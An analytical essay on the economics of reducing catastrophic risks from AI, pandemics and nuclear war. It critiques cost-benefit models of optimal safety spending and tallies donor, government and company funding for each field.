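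With the cautious inputs, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk for the decade by about 0.06 percentage points. If that risk is 1.85 per cent, the package needs to remove only about 3 per cent of it, which seems modest. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated lower risks, so the package would have to remove a larger share. Their 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 works out at about 0.13 per cent a decade, and the package would have to remove almost half of that. Their 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity works out at about 1.2 per cent a decade, of which the package would have to remove 5 per cent. An event that kills five billion people falls between the two in severity.

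About $300 billion of the $320 billion goes to biological threats, although engineered pandemics account for only a small part of the risk that Shulman and Thornley add up. The nuclear and AI measures cost at most $20 billion, so they would pay for themselves if they reduced the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or one in 32,000. A government could reasonably fund them even if it doubted that the biological measures were worth their cost.

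A footnote in the chapter gives a better argument for the biological measures, because it concerns a kind of disaster that has already happened and doesn't depend on a forecast of five billion deaths. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1 per cent a year. Cutting it to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. This argument, too, includes a guess about how well the measures work, and a frequency based on one or two events is unreliable.

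### Does the longtermist argument ask for too much?

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They think the best-known longtermist argument, which rests on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, "overshoots". Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one in a hundred million, a change too small for anyone to detect, would be worth 100 million lives. At $7 million per life, that cut would be worth $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

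A government that budgeted on this basis would soon run out of cheap measures and turn to expensive ones. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley expect voters would not keep such a government in office. They also criticize Matheny's 2007 paper for counting future lives when it calculates the cost of saving a life and then comparing the result with thresholds meant for ordinary health spending.

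Ord disagrees that longtermism leads to this. Many people think that all lives matter equally wherever they are, but don't conclude that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. Similarly, someone can care equally about people in all centuries and still accept limits on what the present generation must give up. Ord also notes that some of his arguments don't depend on the number of future people, and that policymakers can consider what voters will accept. In *The Precipice* he makes a moderate proposal to raise spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of one per cent of world output, with perhaps 1 per cent as a long-term target.

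Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments don't lead to excessive spending, but he replies that they give a finance ministry no threshold for how much a measure must reduce the risk, per billion dollars, to deserve funding. Both points seem right. Longtermists can consistently support a moderate budget, but the limits on sacrifice then determine its size, and the enormous number of future lives has little effect on it.

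Shulman and Thornley also argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, already pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures reduce the risk by less once those are in place. In their example, there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

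The main exception is refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild. These would save few people now alive, so they fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at a much larger budget in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much to spend.

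The model describes a typical person who has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety *x*. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending on safety rises. Someone who survives enjoys a future worth *V*, which a factor *β* discounts to the present. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

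At the best level of spending, the enjoyment lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption just equals the gain from a better chance of survival, or *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*. Multiplying both sides by *x*, dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c*, and writing *s* for the share of income that goes to safety gives

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 at $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption per person a year. Jones assumes a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of 0.01, with a question mark after each. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share of GDP to spend is a little under 1.8 per cent, or about $550 billion a year in the United States.

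Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, so the full model needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent without any spending, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. The danger comes after ten years. On these assumptions, the model's optimum is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent, the optimum is 8.3 per cent of GDP. If the person also cares about one future generation the size of the present population, the optimum is 29.5 per cent.

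Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that could be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. The average depends on how Jones drew the inputs. For example, the risk was spread evenly between 0 and 2 per cent, so only about a tenth of the draws fell below 0.2 per cent, where many sceptics would put it.

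These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the chapter that Jones published later that year gives no simulation results but keeps the main claim, that most scenarios justify spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year. Slides that Jones presented in August 2025 and an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school both repeat the simulation results. In the article, Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

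### When the best budget is zero

In the model, the best budget is zero when even the first dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years of spending, and the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below one, the best budget is zero.

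In the baseline, the three numbers are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, which multiply to 3. If the risk is a fifth as large, or spending is a fifth as effective, the result is 0.6, which is too low to justify any spending. Dividing the baseline risk of 1 per cent by 3 gives a break-even risk of about 0.33 per cent. Jones's exact formula, which avoids the short test's approximations, gives about 0.24 per cent.

The lowest published estimates of AI risk fall below this threshold. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent covers the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 per cent a decade, which is below the threshold, but it would be above if most of the danger fell within the next ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists an estimate of less than 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, which is below the threshold whatever the timing.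 The domain experts' 3 per cent, spread evenly, is about 0.39 per cent a decade, which is above it. So on Jones's formula, the sceptics and the worried experts should disagree about whether to spend anything, as well as about how much.

However, the formula seems to contain an error that makes the test too easy to pass. In the baseline, removing all the removable risk is worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. Yet spending the supposed optimum of 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 per cent of one year's GDP and remove only two thirds of that risk. With GDP at $85,000 per person, each person would pay about $134,000 to cut their chance of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth about $33,000.

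The mismatch arises because the model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year's lost consumption when it compares what people give up with the value of their remaining lives. Counting ten years on both sides divides the result of the test by ten. The baseline then fails, with a best budget of zero, and the break-even risk rises from 0.24 to about 2.4 per cent. The rough figure of 1.8 per cent of GDP becomes 0.18 per cent if the spending lasts ten years. A rough calculation suggests that the best budget would also be zero in most of the simulations, rather than a third of them.

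A higher risk would again justify a large budget. With a 5 per cent chance of extinction within the decade and the other baseline inputs unchanged, the corrected model gives optimal spending of about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Five per cent is the median answer to some versions of the question in Grace's survey of AI researchers, although they were not asked about the next ten years alone.

The corrected baseline's best budget of zero does not show that the world should spend nothing on AI safety. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the hundredth, which leaves little room for cheap early successes. At the baseline rate, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum, spread over several dangers, would lower it by 0.1 points, more than 20 times as much. The gap is large enough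 to decide whether the money is well spent, and neither figure comes from data on what past spending achieved.

A simpler test compares the cost with the value of the lives at stake, without using the curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion. Before discounting, a $100 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or one in 33,000. Jones calls a sum of this size "straightforward to justify" in his slides. If the risk is 1 per cent, the programme has to remove 0.3 per cent of it, which is easy to believe. The share rises to 6 per cent if the risk is 0.05 per cent, and to at least 30 per cent on LeCun's estimate. People who accept the middle estimates can support spending $100 billion without assuming much about what it would achieve, but someone who agrees with LeCun would need strong evidence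 that the programme works.

### What people would pay to remove the risk completely

Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a world where AI has taken over economic decisions, and ask how much consumption a benevolent planner would give up, every year and for ever, to be certain that the AI stays safe. The planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

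The 87.5 per cent figure assumes that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Giving up seven eighths of consumption leaves one eighth, and at that growth rate consumption multiplies by eight in about seven years. In effect, the planner accepts a seven-year delay in becoming rich. A government that has to fund the spending from today's economy faces a much harder choice.

Growiec and Prettner also report that the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even on LeCun's low estimate. But this figure applies after the takeover has already happened, when there is a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later. In the scenario they use to illustrate LeCun's view, the takeover has only a 1 in 200 chance of happening, so a planner today would pay far less.

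The results also depend on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it loses value fairly quickly, which the authors consider realistic, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28 per cent. With a logarithmic utility function, in which extra wealth keeps more of its value, the planner would accept a chance of 45 per cent. The growth rate and discount rate are the same in both cases.

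The larger problem is that the paper relies on willingness to pay for safety without accounting for how much safety money can buy. A household might pay $50,000 for a guarantee against cancer, but this does not show that it should spend $50,000 on any treatment now for sale. The paper shows that a complete solution would be extremely valuable, but whether actual spending is too low depends on what partial solutions cost and achieve.

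### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Each calculation so far has covered one risk or one package by itself. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this approach can give the wrong answer when the sums are large. In their example, two disasters will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to prevent either one, and preventing each costs 35 per cent. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should prevent both.

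Society would give up 40 per cent to prevent one disaster but only 60 per cent, not 80, to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer. Once it has agreed to give up 40 per cent for the first disaster, it would give up at most another 20 points out of the remaining 60 for the second. That is a third of what it has left, less than the 35 per cent that prevention costs. The best policy is therefore to prevent one disaster and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

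Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert the gain from preventing each disaster into a utility measure *B*, and the cost into a similar measure *K*. Society should choose the set of disasters for which

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

is largest. Picking the best project, then the next best, and so on may not find this set. In one of their cases with three disasters, the first is the best to prevent if society can prevent only one, and preventing all three is better still. Yet the best choice of all is to prevent the second and third and leave the first alone.

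Many small projects can together create the same problem. If preventing each of a large number of disasters is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should prevent only about 17 of them if it is moderately risk-averse, and about nine if it is more risk-averse. The ordinary rule still works if utility is logarithmic, or if the total cost is small compared with the economy.

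Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13 per cent of American GDP a year, which would hardly affect what the country could spend on anything else. Jones's figure is much larger, at 15.8 per cent for AI alone, and adding programmes of similar size for pandemics and nuclear war would bring the total to nearly half the economy.

Martin and Pindyck model disasters that destroy consumption and can happen repeatedly, whereas extinction happens once and leaves no survivors. In their model, one danger usually makes it more valuable to prevent another, because a loss hurts people more when they expect to be poor. Deadly risks can also make preventing other dangers less valuable. If a pandemic is likely to kill everyone in 2040, surviving AI in 2035 would probably give people only five more years. Jones notes that his model could include other existential risks through the discount factor,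 but he expects them to be too small to change the results much.

### What the money would buy, and who would pay

In all these models, a government gets more safety by spending more. Jones ends the slides by asking which measures would be effective, and suggests slowing AI development to invest in safety research, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine. The choice of measure could matter more than the size of the budget, since slowing development would forgo benefits, and that loss would not appear in any safety budget. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their nuclear measures.

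Spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold) raises this worry about a budget of $100 billion a year. The commenter points out that many people who work on reducing AI risk already accuse others in the field of increasing it. In Jones's model, by contrast, more spending always lowers the risk.

Even a modest chance of harm can change the result. If Shulman and Thornley's package had an 80 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected cut would be 0.06 points. On their cautious inputs, the benefit would then fall to about $390 billion, slightly less than the cost. With their preferred cut of 0.5 points, the benefit would still easily exceed the cost. The risk of backfiring is therefore a stronger objection to untested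 programmes with a small expected effect than to well-understood ones such as vaccine stockpiles.

The calculations also assume that somebody is willing to pay. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million lives in expectation, fewer than 4 per cent of them American. The United States is rich and populous enough that the American lives saved would alone justify spending $400 billion. In a country of five million people, the same cut would save about 2,750 citizens, worth $19 billion at $7 million each, so that country would not buy the $400 billion package alone.

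International agreements could make even more expensive measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. That is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Each country would still prefer the others to pay. The countries would also have to agree on how to value lives, because a value of a statistical life based on what people can afford gives less weight to deaths in poor countries.

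AI companies also bear little of the risk they create. Jones describes this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory would be safer if all of them slowed down, but each has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do. Jones suggests, among other things, taxing the specialised chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would make the companies pay for some of the risk, but a country that introduced it alone might drive some of the work abroad.

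## How much money and how many people go to this work?

Donors are on course to commit about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. They give much less to work on the worst pandemics, and even less to work on nuclear war. Governments spend far more than donors on biological and nuclear threats, but mainly to deal with ordinary epidemics, terrorists and rival states. How small these fields look therefore depends heavily on which spending one counts.

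### Grants for AI safety

The most commonly quoted figures are out of date. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, estimated that the world spent about $50 million on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people worked on them in 2022. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, later used funders' grant databases to calculate a total of $111.2 million for 2024 in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. He counted only work on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs.

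McAleese credited $63.6 million of this to Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives higher figures for AI safety, with $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion on track for 2026. Using the funder's own 2024 figure instead of McAleese's nearly doubles the world total for that year, to about $216 million. Much of the gap is probably because Coefficient Giving includes security work and efforts to bring new people into the field, and does not publish all its grants.

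The most complete list of funders is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who seek or give grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
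| Others | about $30M | about $60M |
| Total | about $550M | about $1,800M |

Several of these entries are guesses. The 2026 entry for Longview is double the increase its website showed between the end of 2025 and June. The OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million in grants when the digest appeared. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organisations that make grants themselves. The 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving is also $49 million higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, and correcting it lowers that year's total to about $500 million. These problems don't change the main finding that funding has grown enormously since 2024.

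Commitments in a given year can exceed spending in that year because many large grants last for years. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is more than the worldwide total McAleese found for 2024. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not share their developers' aims, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Researchers will therefore spend part of the 2026 total in 2027 and 2028.

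The number of people has grown more slowly. McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He listed the organisations he knew of, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and research, and guessed a number for each. This method can easily miss people who spend only part of their time on safety. His list was also longer than in 2022, so some of the apparent growth since then comes from organisations he had previously left out.

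A 2025 *New York Times* article, reprinted in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, put McAleese's figure of about $100 million at 0.03 per cent of the spending Jones thinks justified, which is 1 per cent of GDP. The 2026 total would be about 0.6 per cent of that spending.

### New money from AI companies

Funding for this work may grow substantially. In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He drew on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually.

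This projection covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody has promised to spend at that rate. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, and about a third of that went to AI safety. AI safety would gain around $13 billion a year if all the new donors had the same priorities, and $2 billion if they gave it 5 per cent, which would still double the field's funding.

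Some of the assets that could fund this work are now shares in Anthropic, which listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and at least one founder's early giving will go to a savings scheme for American children.

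OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has also grown from a minor donor into a very large one. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it gave about $7.6 million in 2024 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026. Its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March. Most of the $1 billion is for health, jobs and communities. What the foundation calls "AI resilience" includes defences against biological threats and work to make AI tools safer for young people, so much of the $250 million in the table would fall outside McAleese's definition. The growth from 2024 to 2026 is therefore somewhat smaller than the totals suggest.

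A field that relies on AI fortunes could lose its funding if AI shares collapse. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes this point about the independent groups that investigate AI companies, whose budgets increasingly depend on those companies' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, already have much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the leading companies would lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after such a crash. That could be true if AI progress slowed, but the systems already built would still need monitoring.

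### Elections, and a critic's total

Donors also spend on politics, which lists of research grants usually omit. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the 2026 election cycle. This is more than two fifths of McAleese's total for all AI safety work in 2024. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at midyear. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give it another $25 million but withdrew the offer, partly because of a staff revolt.

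Whether to include the $48 million depends on what the donors wanted it to achieve. A law that requires companies to test for catastrophic risks could do more for safety than a large research programme. But some donors told Curi that they mainly wanted to stop the industry from using its money to frighten candidates into silence, and the candidates who win may regulate data centres or children's chatbots instead.

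Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises the AI safety movement, puts its funding at $2.879 billion. Her total combines past grants with projections, so it covers several years. Treating it as annual spending would overstate the 2026 total by about 60 per cent and the 2025 total nearly sixfold. She is right that the movement is no longer poor, but it was poor in the years that the early claims of neglect were about.

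### Governments, and the contrast with China

Government bodies that test advanced AI have small budgets compared with the largest donor's. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, whose budget by 2025 was about £66 million a year. Congress gave the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about $10 million in 2024. The two budgets total roughly $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. A draft American bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the American centre, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to approve the money in a separate budget.

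Adding up public and private funding can count some money twice. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

In China, independent safety organisations have almost no money. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, attributes this more to charity regulations than to a lack of interest. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. But the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and donors mostly choose approved causes such as health and education. Another law from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

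Safety work in China happens mostly in universities, companies and institutions close to the state, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds advanced models. The country's counterpart to the AI security institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people who work elsewhere, and it has no budget or staff of its own. A count of charitable grants would wrongly put Chinese spending near zero, because state laboratories pay for safety research out of their general budgets. The main difference is that young researchers in Beijing, unlike those in San Francisco or London, usually cannot get grants to pursue ideas that no government or company values yet.

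### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies employ many of the field's researchers but disclose little about what they spend. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave what she calls a rough estimate of their safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). As Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4 per cent) work full-time on safety. OpenAI employs about 200 of the 373, and xAI two or three.

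There is no common definition of safety staff, so one company may count the people who test a model for knowledge of bioweapons while another puts them in a security or product team. Even a single team can be hard to count from outside. McAleese estimated 30 people for Google DeepMind, but one of his readers thought there were more than 40. Olson's percentage is good evidence that full-time safety researchers are a small minority, but it cannot establish whether their share at a particular company is 2 or 6 per cent.

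McAleese also estimated what company teams cost. He multiplied the size of each team by average pay, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. Doubling seemed reasonable because total costs at two safety nonprofits were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. His estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He suspected this was too low, because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

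Newer data from Anthropic suggest that he was right. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it divides its computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so counting some of it as safety would give a higher share. Soni also reports that safety's share was 12 per cent in research that AI carried out itself, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12 per cent as the share of research computing that AI-driven work used.

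The 6 per cent can be converted into a rough upper limit in dollars. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Six per cent of that is $537 million for the half-year, or about $1.1 billion a year. The true figure is lower, because the $8.95 billion includes the cost of serving customers and the 6 per cent applies only to research. If research used half the computing, safety's share would be about $540 million a year. That is still 17 times McAleese's estimate for four companies, even without salaries.

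Anthropic's share is a poor guide to the industry's, because a week in July may not be typical and the company presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. Its draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), although the company told investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

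Publications are another measure of priorities. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to judge whether 378 papers and posts by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were about safety, based on their titles. But companies have good reasons to publish safety research and keep their best training methods secret, so this approach probably overstates how much of their effort goes to safety.

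### A worked total for 2025

Together, these pieces give a rough estimate of global spending on AI safety in 2025 as a share of AI investment. The investment figure used here is the $150 billion that AI startups raised that year, according to PYMNTS's *AI Firms Build $150B Funding Fortress* (2025).

A narrow definition includes only grants from donors, which total about $500 million. A middle definition adds about $100 million for the British and American government institutes, plus the cost of safety teams inside companies. If we assume that Olson's 373 people earn an average of $500,000, those teams cost about $370 million under McAleese's doubling rule.

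A broad definition also includes academic work on related problems, such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. McAleese cites a rough estimate that academia contributes about as much as effective altruist funders, which suggests another $500 million. The broad definition also includes product safety, such as filters for abusive requests, fraud monitoring and protections for children. Companies do not publish these costs, so the $3 billion in the table is an assumption.

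| Definition | Total for 2025 | Share of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: grants from donors | $0.5 billion | 0.3% |
| Middle: plus government institutes and company safety teams | $1.0 billion | 0.7% |
| Broad: plus academic research and product safety | $4.5 billion | 3% |

The broad total is nine times the narrow one, and two thirds of the broad total is an assumption. Two people who put world spending on AI safety at 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent of spending on AI may therefore disagree only about what counts as safety.

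The shares depend almost as much on the denominator. The $150 billion excludes the roughly $400 billion that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spent on data centres from their own funds in 2025. Including that spending cuts the three shares to about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 per cent.

All these shares are small, but it is hard to say how large they should be. A data centre used to answer customers' questions does not need a matching amount of safety research, and if AI investment doubled next year while safety spending stayed the same, the share would halve. The share is more useful for tracking change. If AI is becoming more capable mainly because of investment, a falling share would be some evidence that safety work is falling behind.

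### Biological risk, and the budget of a McDonald's

Coefficient Giving is also the best guide to private funding for work against the worst pandemics, because it has long been the largest donor in that field. It committed $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Its AI safety budget is still more than six times as large. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme will add to the total, but the foundation has not said how it will divide the money between biological threats and its other priorities.

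The best-known figure in this field is the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that the convention had just four employees and an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. In 2022, its member states agreed to add only one post.

The comparison with a restaurant is accurate, but a better one is with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the equivalent ban on chemical weapons. It has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million a year. It is larger mainly because it inspects factories and supervises the destruction of stockpiles, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments tried to negotiate a system of checks for the convention in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected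 the draft.

The budget is therefore small largely because of a political decision. With another $50 million from a donor, the convention's office could organise more meetings and help more countries write their laws, but it still could not inspect laboratories without the members' consent. The world also spends more than $1.4 million on preventing biological weapons, since national governments do much of that work through intelligence agencies, export controls and laboratory regulators.

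### Nuclear risk after MacArthur

Private funding for nuclear security has shrunk while AI safety funding has grown. Donors gave nuclear security roughly $50 million a year until the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that supplied a third or more of the money, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its departure left roughly $30 million a year. Redwood Research's latest grant from Coefficient Giving, at more than $35 million a year, would exceed all private funding for nuclear security.

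Other donors have replaced some of the money. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists a $2.5 million grant in January 2024 for the "Averting Armageddon" project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which the fund's managers recommended to outside donors. The fund's own grants in October 2026 were much smaller: $100,000 for talks on the nuclear risks of AI, $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear use, and $70,000 to assess plans for a centre that would help countries tell accidents in orbit from attacks. One fund's grants cannot represent the field, but sums of this size can evidently pay for discussions between Chinese, Russian and American experts.

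Governments spend far more than private donors. The US Department of Energy alone has about $2.5 billion a year to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, some 80 times what private donors give. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has around 2,500 staff, though many of them work on power stations, medicine and farming. These programmes probably reduce the chance of nuclear terrorism and of new nuclear states, but do less about the danger that Ord and others worry about most, a large war between countries that already have the weapons. Private donors are among the few who pay people outside government to study how such a war might start, so losing $20 million a year of their funding could matter more than a comparison with government budgets would suggest.

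### What should count?

One way to measure spending on catastrophic risk is to count only money intended to reduce it. Ord does this in a note to *The Precipice*, where he estimates spending aimed at existential risk at around $100 million a year. The alternative is to count all spending that reduces the risk, whatever its purpose. That would include a vaccine factory that a government builds for influenza, since it could save millions of people in an engineered pandemic.

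Counting by purpose shows how many people are trying to prevent the worst disasters. It is less useful for judging how much a new donor could add, because money spent for other reasons may already have bought the cheapest protection. Counting by effect includes that money, but requires a guess about how much of each budget to count. Ord cites $1.6 billion in American federal spending on biosecurity and says only a small part of it is for the very worst pandemics. If 5 per cent of the money helps against them, the total to count is $80 million, a little more than Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2025. If 20 per cent helps, the total is $320 million, nearly five times those grants. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between these percentages, and including wider budgets for pandemic preparedness would add to the uncertainty.

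Spending on deterrence is even harder to classify. The nine nuclear-armed states spent around $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. People who think fear of retaliation has prevented a third world war may regard this as the largest programme against global catastrophe in history. Others see the arsenals as the cause of the danger. If they are right, the spending increases the risk that the smaller budgets are meant to reduce. Excluding the money avoids taking sides but omits most of what governments do about nuclear war.

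Spending understates the attention given to diplomacy, because diplomacy costs so little. Measured in dollars, arms control will always look neglected, even when presidents give it their personal attention. The salaries of the officials who negotiated cuts in the American and Soviet arsenals were trivial compared with the cost of the weapons, yet their agreements helped remove tens of thousands of warheads.

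Safety work on AI products often has commercial value too. OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique makes models less likely to give harmful answers and also much easier to sell. Companies would pay for such work even if they knew nothing of existential risk, so counting all of it overstates their concern, but excluding it leaves out methods that safety researchers rely on. Anyone who thinks some safety work backfires would subtract that work from the total. One commenter on McAleese's overview suspects that research on models' inner workings backfires in this way.

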